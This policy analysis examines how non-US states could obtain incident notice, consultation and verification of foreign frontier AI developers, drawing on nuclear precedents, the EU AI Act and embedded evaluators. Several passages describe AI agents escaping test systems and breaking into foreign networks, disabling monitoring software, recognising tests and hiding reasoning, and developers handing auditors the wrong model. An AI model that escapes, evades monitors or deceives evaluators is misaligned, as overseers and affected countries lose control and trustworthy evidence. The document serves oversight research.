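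| Ireland, Sellafield | Suspend the MOX plant | Law of the sea; ITLOS, then arbitration | Order to share information and consult; no suspension | None from the order; closed in 2011 for business reasons |
| Lithuania, Astravets | A proper assessment and a justified site | Espoo Convention; meetings of the parties | Several findings of breach | Stress tests; plant runs on the same site |
| Complaints about Hinkley Point C | Notice and consultation | Espoo and Aarhus conventions; their committees | Late invitation to comment | None |
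| Austria, Hinkley Point C | Cancel approval of the subsidy | EU rules on state aid; EU courts | Lost in 2018 and 2020 | None |
| Denmark, Barsebäck | Closure | None; diplomacy | Sweden closed both reactors | Shut in 1999 and 2005 |
| Australia and New Zealand, French tests | Stop the tests | International law on sovereignty and the high seas; ICJ | French promise, which the Court held binding | Tests moved underground |

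Neighbours of foreign nuclear plants have often obtained information and consultation, though often late or incomplete. Britain invited German comments on Hinkley Point C after it had approved the plant, and the parties to the Espoo Convention found repeated breaches in how Belarus answered Lithuania. Neighbours plausibly also win safety measures often, but seldom a closure.

The evidence that neighbours have obtained safety measures is weaker. Outside pressure led to a serious review of the plant itself only at Temelín and Astravets, and EU experts did much of the work in both cases. It is hard to know what the Czechs and Belarusians would have done without their neighbours' complaints.

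Closures were rare, and the two governments that did stop had reasons of their own. The EU's expansion is a major exception. Before ten countries joined in 2004, the EU reviewed the candidates' reactors, and according to the European Court of Justice, some had to shut as a result. Lithuania agreed to close Ignalina, which supplied most of its electricity, and Slovakia and Bulgaria also gave up Soviet-designed reactors. The EU helped to pay for the closures. A foreign demand for closure can therefore succeed if the other side badly wants something in return and receives compensation, but the United States doesn't want anything from Norway as badly as Lithuania wanted to join the EU.

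These disputes are also a small and unusual sample. Most are between European governments, often within the EU, and countries with fewer ties might do worse. Quiet cooperation between neighbours is also seldom reported.

### How well the comparison fits AI

A reactor stays at a known site. An AI data centre also has an address, and satellites can often spot it, but the model can be moved elsewhere as a file. A duty to inform others should therefore apply to the company and its models, not to one building. This duty matters more for AI than for reactors because exposed states are less able to detect an AI accident themselves. Sweden's instruments picked up Chernobyl within two days, whereas Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI.

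The zone of harm is harder to map for an AI agent than for a nuclear plant. Engineers can estimate where the wind would carry fallout from Temelín, but an escaped agent can reach any country with a vulnerable network. Nobody could have identified Australia in advance as the country at risk from OpenAI's test. This makes it hard to choose which countries to notify in advance. It hardly affects warnings after an incident, because the developer's logs may list the exact systems the agent entered, which is more precise than a fallout map.

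Nuclear law also requires a government to license a reactor before it runs, so the Espoo Convention can require notice to neighbours before that decision. Frontier models need no such approval in the United States, so something else would have to trigger the notice, such as the start of a very large training run or a developer's finding that a model has dangerous abilities. A foreign government would not know when this happened, so the trigger would work only if American law required the company to report it.

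The most serious difference for anyone who wants inspections is that AI has no science of loss of control comparable to nuclear engineering. The Austrian and Czech experts disagreed about valves, but they could argue over test results and accepted engineering standards, and they settled nine concerns outright. A foreign inspector's approval would therefore mean much less for a frontier model than for a reactor.

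Part of the problem is ordinary computer security, though, and the experts could agree on that part. They could check whether a test system is connected to the internet, whether an alarm sounds if an agent leaves the system, and who receives the alarm. Several of the 2026 break-ins started with failures of this kind. A list of concerns like Austria's could work for these questions even if nobody can certify the model as safe.

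No treaty in force requires notice of AI incidents. Governments negotiated the treaty on nuclear accidents in five months, so they can move quickly if they want to, but they had just lived through Chernobyl. The AI break-ins of 2026 did far less damage. The French case suggests a modest substitute for a treaty. If an American president publicly promised to warn other countries, and clearly meant the promise to be binding, those countries could argue that it bound the United States in law. A promise by OpenAI would not have that effect.

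Finally, a reactor has a limited number of neighbours. Austria dealt with one government, could disrupt its border traffic and had a vote on its entry to the EU. Sierra Leone has no comparable leverage over the United States. In the Hinkley case, the committee's test covered any country that could not exclude a significant impact. Applied to a catastrophic loss of control of AI, that test would cover almost every country. The French nuclear tests are the closest parallel because their effects reached countries thousands of kilometres away, and in that case the affected countries acted together.

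### The demands that survive

Of the arrangements neighbours have obtained, notice of incidents transfers best to AI, because it doesn't depend on geography, licensing or settled safety science. The nuclear treaty is too narrow to copy word for word. An AI version should cover an agent that breaks into a foreign system but does little damage, because the next one might use the same flaw to do much more. It should also set a deadline in hours, because the nuclear treaty's "forthwith" could allow weeks of internal checking. A hotline like the one between Vienna and Prague would help prevent a warning from sitting unread, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did.

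A right to ask questions and receive written answers would also work well for AI. The Convention on Nuclear Safety already requires the United States and China to answer other governments' questions about their reactors, while leaving them in control of those reactors. They could answer questions about AI in the same way and withhold details that would help a thief. However, the Convention's three-year review cycle would be far too slow for AI. Proposals for an AI body like the IAEA go further and would require inspectors, which is a harder demand to meet.

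Consultation before a release suits AI less well than nuclear plants, because AI has no licensing decision to consult about and no short list of neighbours. It could still work if exposed states chose a few representatives and asked for talks only about models that the developer's own tests rate as dangerous. They would have to ask early. Lithuania waited three years for its first ruling and nearly eight for the ruling on the plant's site, by which time the plant was almost finished. An AI company could train, release and retire several models in that time.

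Neighbours' requests for specific safety measures carry over to AI where engineers know what to ask for, as with sealed test systems. A demand to shut a project down is the weakest kind of request. Such demands usually failed even against reactors, and shutting down an AI project, unlike closing a reactor, would not stop people from using a model whose weights had been copied.

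## Why market rules miss models that are never released

Lithuania could not close the Belarusian nuclear plant at Astravets, but it could refuse to buy the plant's electricity. An exposed state has a similar power over AI. Without a treaty or American consent, it can set conditions for what a company sells to the country's hospitals and banks, even though it cannot decide what that company trains in Texas. But a developer can use a dangerous model for months without selling it to anyone, and conditions on sales do not apply during that time.

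### The case for a joint condition of entry

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use their market power together, in an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They argue that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that the United States has failed to regulate. Under their proposal, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU would admit a developer to their combined markets only if it accepted mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and an incident reporting system.

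Countries can make a stronger threat by acting together. Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 units a year, of which 15 come from the EU and 20 from the other countries in the group. It would accept any condition that cost less than 15 to avoid exclusion from the EU alone, and any condition that cost less than 35 to avoid exclusion from the whole group. The EU could therefore secure an audit that costs 2 by itself, but it would need the group to secure a delay that costs 20.

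The condition could also affect how developers build their models. Leicht grants that such rules formally govern only market entry, but he thinks this limit matters less in practice because a developer cannot feasibly make a wholly separate product for each market.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested a weaker condition. In a video message to the AI safety summit in Barbados, he argued that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris declaration, dpa-AFX reports. A company could meet that condition just by signing. He went further in mid-November, calling for audits and certification before release, but only for models aimed at children and teenagers, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). In the same video he proposed raising about €50 billion over five years to help keep Mistral at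 the frontier. Given that support for Mistral, an American developer might reasonably wonder whether a French entry rule was really meant to protect children or to shield the company from competition.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Act defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a model "on the Union market" (text reproduced by Springlex, 2024). This includes free models, so the Act also covers a Chinese company that offers Europeans free downloads as part of its business. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that carries out the developer's duties on its behalf (definitions on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

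The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how the models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days.

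Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission counts loss of control among the risks that developers must address. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use.

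A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Companies reserve their chips well before training starts, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass. If a company intends to sell the model in Europe, the Commission can therefore hear about it months before training is finished.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers a model's whole life. Companies that sign it agree to:

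- write a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission;
- run lighter tests at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of computing;
- protect the model's weights from theft;
- report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, around the time of its release;
- report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of learning about it.

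The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A deadline for warning victims, similar to the Code's reporting deadline, would have given Australia notice of the Medicare break-in more than three weeks earlier. But the Code's reports go to European regulators, and the model involved in the break-in was unreleased.

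### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the AI Act is less clear. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check its provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks. But the Act defines a model's provider as someone who develops it and places it on the market. A company that had not yet placed a model on the market could argue that it was not the model's provider.

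The AI Office started using its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests that the Office sent on 29 August. One went to developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

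Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Although the title makes them sound optional, the requests are probably legally binding, as Mondaq says, because Article 91 obliges a provider to answer and the Act allows fines for refusing or for giving misleading information.

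By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48. It had not named the companies, and the requests did not mean that any of them had broken the law. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt more than a fine.

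These requests are some evidence against Leicht's view that the EU keeps putting off enforcement. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. But enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). He wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replies to such critics that the rules cover a model's life cycle, Arab48 reports. Her reply is a good answer only for models that the developer means to sell in Europe.

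### Two models under the same rules

Suppose an American company trains two models in Texas. It plans to sell the first in Europe next spring and to use the second only internally, to write code and run experiments that help build later models. The table shows how the EU's rules would probably apply to each if the company has signed the Code.

| Stage | Model for sale in the EU | Model for internal AI research |
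|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company notifies the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold | No clear duty |
| Training and testing | The Code requires regular risk checks and protection of the weights | The exclusion for research and development probably applies |
| Use by the company's staff | The Code's duties continue | Disputed |
| First sale in the EU | The Act's duties for models clearly apply | Never happens |
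| After the sale | The company reports serious incidents, and the AI Office can restrict or withdraw the model | The AI Office has no product to withdraw |

The company could delay its duties for the first model by claiming it has not decided whether to sell the model in Europe. But those duties would become clear no later than when a European customer got access.

How the Act treats the second model depends on several provisions that conflict. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service, in the text published by ETO AGORA. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the duties for models apply once the models "are placed on the market" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The company never sells the second model, so it is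 never placed on the market.

The Commission's best reply is that the same recital, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, says models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital otherwise exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also treats models with systemic risk as outside the exemption. The Commission could add that a model that writes the code for the company's next product is essential to that product.

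The company has a good argument that it needs no exemption because its duties never began. The recital also excludes models used before release solely for "research, development and prototyping". The EU's top court has held that a recital cannot override a law's articles, so the word "always" may not help the Commission much.

Apollo Research argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends with any deployment, including internal deployment. On this reading, the Act could apply once staff start using an AI system in their daily work. Apollo Research admits that this is less certain for general-purpose models. The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use by a customer or "for own use in the Union", and Recital 97, quoted by Open Future (2025), distinguishes models from systems.

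The company might have put a system into service in the EU if engineers in Dublin used the second model through a coding assistant, but probably not if only engineers in San Francisco did. Even the use in Dublin would trigger few duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include AI research. The strict duties may therefore never apply to the second model, however capable it becomes.

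Suppose the agent in OpenAI's internal test had broken into a Portuguese health portal instead of Australia's. Portugal could have pointed out that Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI could have replied that this phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, not to a laboratory test that went wrong, and OpenAI would probably have won the argument. Portugal's laws against hacking would still have applied, but they would not have given the AI Office the right to inspect the model.

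A limited release can also stay outside the EU's market rules. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, about 200 of them by June, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*. Anthropic had placed the model on the EU market if, for example, one of them was a bank using it in Frankfurt, but not if they were all American companies using it in the United States. An escaped agent could have reached Frankfurt just as easily in either case.

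The EU has a better case with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Once Anthropic offered Fable 5 in Europe, its duties arguably covered the shared underlying model, including what Anthropic knew about how it behaved without those safeguards.

### Ways to reach the internal model

The EU could start by requiring developers to report every serious incident from a model's training and testing before its first European sale, including break-ins outside the EU. This would discourage developers from hiding accidents and give regulators a record of the product's history. But the report might arrive months after the accident, too late for a victim to fix the security flaw. Developers would not have to report anything about a model they never sold.

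A company-wide condition would go further by requiring any company that sold one model in Europe to report on all its frontier models, including those it used only internally. A 2024 EU directive similarly makes some large foreign companies responsible for human rights and environmental harm in their operations worldwide, though the EU has since narrowed it under pressure from business and foreign governments, including the US.

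The developer in the earlier example earns 15 units from the EU. If its internal model speeds up research worth 60 units, it will leave the EU rather than give up the model. If a quarterly report on the model costs only 1 unit, it will write the report and stay. By threatening to exclude the developer from its market, the EU can therefore probably obtain information about an internal model, but it is unlikely to stop the developer from using it.

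A company might try to avoid the condition by moving its internal model into a separate firm, so the EU would have to treat affiliated companies as one. Even then, threatening to exclude a developer from the EU market would not work if it had nothing to sell. For example, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2024 that the first product of his new company, Safe Superintelligence, would be a safe superintelligence, and that the company would do nothing else until then.

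The Commission might also learn about internal models from employees. The AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with model developers, according to Help Net Security. An engineer could use it to reveal that a company was cutting corners on an unreleased model, but the Commission might have no power to act on the information.

The state of origin can regulate internal models directly because its rules need not depend on a sale. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency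 Services, normally every three months. These duties would therefore cover the second model in the example if its training and its developer's revenue exceeded the thresholds, even though European law might never apply to it.

But the law does little for people in other countries. It lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government but makes no provision for sending them abroad. A company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified.

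New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws could be short-lived, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Exposed states could still ask California to share the summaries with a few foreign safety institutes. California might have to change its law first, but the companies would not have to write anything new. This would also be a smaller request than asking the EU to regulate what happens in a Californian office.

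### How the leverage can reverse

Rules on market access work only if the developer wants to sell and its government lets it. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to both models. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

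Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or even transfer them within the country. Lawyers writing for Mondaq call the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

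The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the suspected way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law that would let the government do so through a clear and fair process.

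A country can help a developer test a model and still lose access to it because of a decision made in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost access along with everyone else.

The order also restricted Anthropic's internal use of its own models by barring foreign employees from using them. The EU could not have done this, and its AI Office might not even be entitled to ask about internal use. The US government had this power because Anthropic operates on American territory. But the order limited who could use the models, and did nothing to make American engineers' use of them safer.

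Five days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he was glad that American officials recognised the danger. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep its best models to itself. After pleading for American models in June, Macron was in a weak position to threaten to keep them out a few months later.

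But the United States also loses when it cuts off its customers. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. It could restore supply, but Washington would decide who counted as trusted, and a government that wanted to stay on the list might hesitate to impose strict conditions on American developers.

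Brookings recommends that middle powers make a modest joint effort to preserve their choice of suppliers and their bargaining power. This would make a threat to exclude a developer more believable. Suppose European customers gain 30 units a year from a model that earns its developer 15 units in Europe. If Europe excluded the model, it would lose twice as much as the developer, so the developer might ignore the threat. If Europeans could get 25 of those 30 units from another supplier, they would lose only 5, and the developer would have good reason to accept an audit.

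## How a foreign developer's safety claims could be checked

A developer that accepts an audit to keep its foreign customers can still give the auditors an easy test or the wrong model. A foreign government therefore needs to know exactly what it wants the auditors to check. It also has to get its answer without receiving the model's weights.

### Four things to check

The simplest claim to check is that the developer ran a test as reported. An outsider needs the tasks, the settings and the transcripts, which record everything the model did, and ideally a chance to repeat some runs. This access shows whether the reported score is accurate, but the outsider also needs a complete list of runs to tell whether the developer left out a test that went badly. There can be too much material for people to review themselves. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and another researcher spent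 six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details.

An accurate score is of little use if the developer tested one model and uses another. An inspector could check this with a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the whole file of weights. Changing a single weight changes the code, but nobody can rebuild the weights from it. The inspector would record the fingerprint during the test and later compare it with that of the model running in the data centre. Someone has to watch the calculation or trust the hardware that performs it, since a dishonest developer could send the old code again. The fingerprint covers only the weights, so the inspector would have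 to record the model's safeguards and tools too. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. After any update, even a harmless one, the model would no longer match the inspector's record.

Confirming that a developer has no larger, undisclosed model is much harder. The best evidence is a count of the company's chips, with records of what they were doing, since more tests of the known model wouldn't reveal another one. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second. In 90 days they could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company's records account for only 2 × 10²⁶, the missing 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be enough to train a model at 11 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips may have been idle, so the inspector would need to ask. The count would also leave out any chips that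 the company rented under another name.

Checking that a developer keeps to agreed limits takes more than a single visit. In the Paris declaration, published on Government.nl, for example, developers committed to having ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. A visitor could watch a drill and see that the shutdown mechanism works that day. To know that nobody has bypassed it since, an evaluator would need continuing access to monitoring records and to employees who feel free to talk. Employees may not feel free to do so. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety, and thezvi warns in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this could discourage others, whether or not the firings were justified.

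### What the safety institutes can see

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. They depend on the developers' goodwill, because their agreements with OpenAI are voluntary (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Their work can still uncover serious faults. Early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built. After its release, they found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. They combined these with a way of hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time.

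This kind of access is good for checking test results. An institute that tests both the early version and the released one can also see whether they behave differently, but it cannot tell whether the company has a larger model that it hasn't offered for testing.

Several governments' institutes also test models together through an international network. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Such exercises help institutes compare their methods, but they don't provide access to a model that a company keeps private. The signatories of the Paris declaration want the network to make results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would help countries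 that have no institute. But the developers promised to support independent evaluators only in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so the declaration gives the institutes no new access.

### The evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see far more than outside testers can. After Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit them, Anthropic named Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as a partner. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators.

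| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty | Anthropic | Models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Early stage, with less access than METR |
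| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Four months; OpenAI can withhold some information |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

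METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

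OpenAI has given its evaluators less access than Altman promised. They can see some of the company's source code and training data, and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work and that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees. A more basic gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows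 its own safety rules, as thezvi points out.

The evaluators report to the companies and, with redactions, to the public. Transluce will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the announcements includes a promise to send a copy to a foreign government, so Norwegian officials would apparently have to rely on the published versions. Norway could reasonably ask for the unredacted findings in confidence, on the same terms as the board committee. Sharing them would require no new tests, and they would contain no model weights.

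A foreign government might still doubt the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose them. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, although Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic and Accenture also already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article cites an open letter from evaluators who think embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), although The American Conservative described the $1 billion as Anthropic's payment to Accenture.

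A court may eventually uncover more than any evaluator, because a judge can order a company to produce documents it would prefer to keep private, though Norway would see only those that became public. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### The trade-off between checking and secrecy

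Inspectors might steal a model, which is a reason to limit what they can take away, but some of the evidence they need is also secret. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see much of this material and publish their conclusions.

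Readers who rely on an outside evaluator's review of private evidence must trust the evaluator's judgement as well as the company's honesty. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report whose section on automated AI research relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR had seen some of that evidence but had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

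Secrecy does little to stop a foreign government from checking test results or fingerprints. It makes an undisclosed model much harder to find, because the inspector would need the computing records that Anthropic is reluctant to publish. An evaluator who had seen those records could certify only that no model above a certain size was missing from the company's list, without revealing how many chips the company had. Norway would have to trust the evaluator's competence and honesty, so it should want a say in choosing the evaluator, or a second evaluator whom the company had not chosen.

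The foreign government also has secrets to protect. If Norway, for example, handed over its test tasks in advance, the developer could train the model to pass them. The two sides could instead run the tests on a locked-down computer that would prevent the developer from copying the tasks and Norway from copying the model's weights. Both sides would have to trust the computer, and even one trial would make the tasks less useful for later tests, since the model's answers might reveal to the developer what Norway had asked.

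### What an international agency would count

In *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. The agency would coordinate governments and enforce a few global prohibitions, most obviously on weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Chesterman would leave many risks to standards developed by industry.

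He draws on the early history of nuclear power. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed giving an international body exclusive control of atomic energy, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union refused. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest role. It helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept checks that they use it only for peaceful purposes.

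This bargain is a poor fit for exposed states. IAEA inspectors mainly check countries that have no nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States or China to accept inspections, and they have opened some civilian sites only by choice. An AI agency that copied this system would inspect countries like Norway and leave developers in California mostly uninspected. Norway would want the reverse, but it has little to offer in return, since it had no plans to build a frontier model and so would give up nothing by promising not to.

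Nuclear inspectors count uranium and plutonium. In a draft treaty on superintelligence, they would count chips instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Their checks would work as follows:

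1. Governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. They also track new chips from the few factories that make them.
2. Owners keep large groups of chips only at monitored sites. Elsewhere, nobody may have more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
3. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
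4. The coalition bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need its approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free of both.

At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Someone hiding that many chips could therefore evade the approval rule within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

The ban would be strict enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which used about four times the permitted amount of computing. Counting chips would still not be enough, because better methods let developers get more ability out of the same computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. That is the weakest part of the plan, because research may need very little equipment and so is harder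 to detect than a data centre, which uses a lot of electricity.

The plan needs American and Chinese consent from the start. The two countries would be the first members of the council in charge, and each would also run its own checks. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow, with sanctions for some of those that refuse. They admit that the political will does not exist, that the checks could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

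Norway would benefit from a halt that worked, even without a seat on the council. It could take some comfort from the United States and China inspecting each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating, but they might agree to ignore a violation that suited them both. Norway would do better with a smaller treaty that dropped the ban, used the chip count to confirm that each developer had declared its largest models, and let a few other countries appoint inspectors. The United States and China would still have to consent, but neither would have to halt.

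### What Norway would need to see

Suppose an American company tells Norway that its new agent has passed a loss-of-control evaluation. In each of 3,000 runs, the agent had a chance to copy itself out of a sealed system or switch off the software that was monitoring it, and it never tried. To confirm this, Norway would need an evaluator it trusted to see:

- the test plan, written beforehand, with a definition of what counted as an attempt;
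- a list of all the runs, including any that the company discarded;
- several hundred transcripts that the evaluator picked at random, with the model's written reasoning;
- a repeat of some runs, plus a few tasks that the company had never seen;
- matching fingerprints and settings for the model in the test and the models that customers and staff use;
- enough of the computing records to rule out a larger model that had skipped the test.

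Some of this access already exists. At OpenAI, for instance, Transluce will be able to read raw reasoning and many transcripts, and test at least one internal-only model. All the access on the list would give Norway good grounds to believe the company's claim without the weights leaving the company's computers.

If the agent made no escape attempts in 3,000 runs, Norway would still not know that it was safe. Norway could be 95 per cent confident only that the agent would try to escape less than once in 1,000 runs under the same conditions. If customers then gave the agent a million similar tasks, it could make up to 1,000 attempts within that limit.

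Real conditions would also differ from those of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse when several agents work together. The agent might also have recognised that it was being tested, and its written reasoning might not show this.

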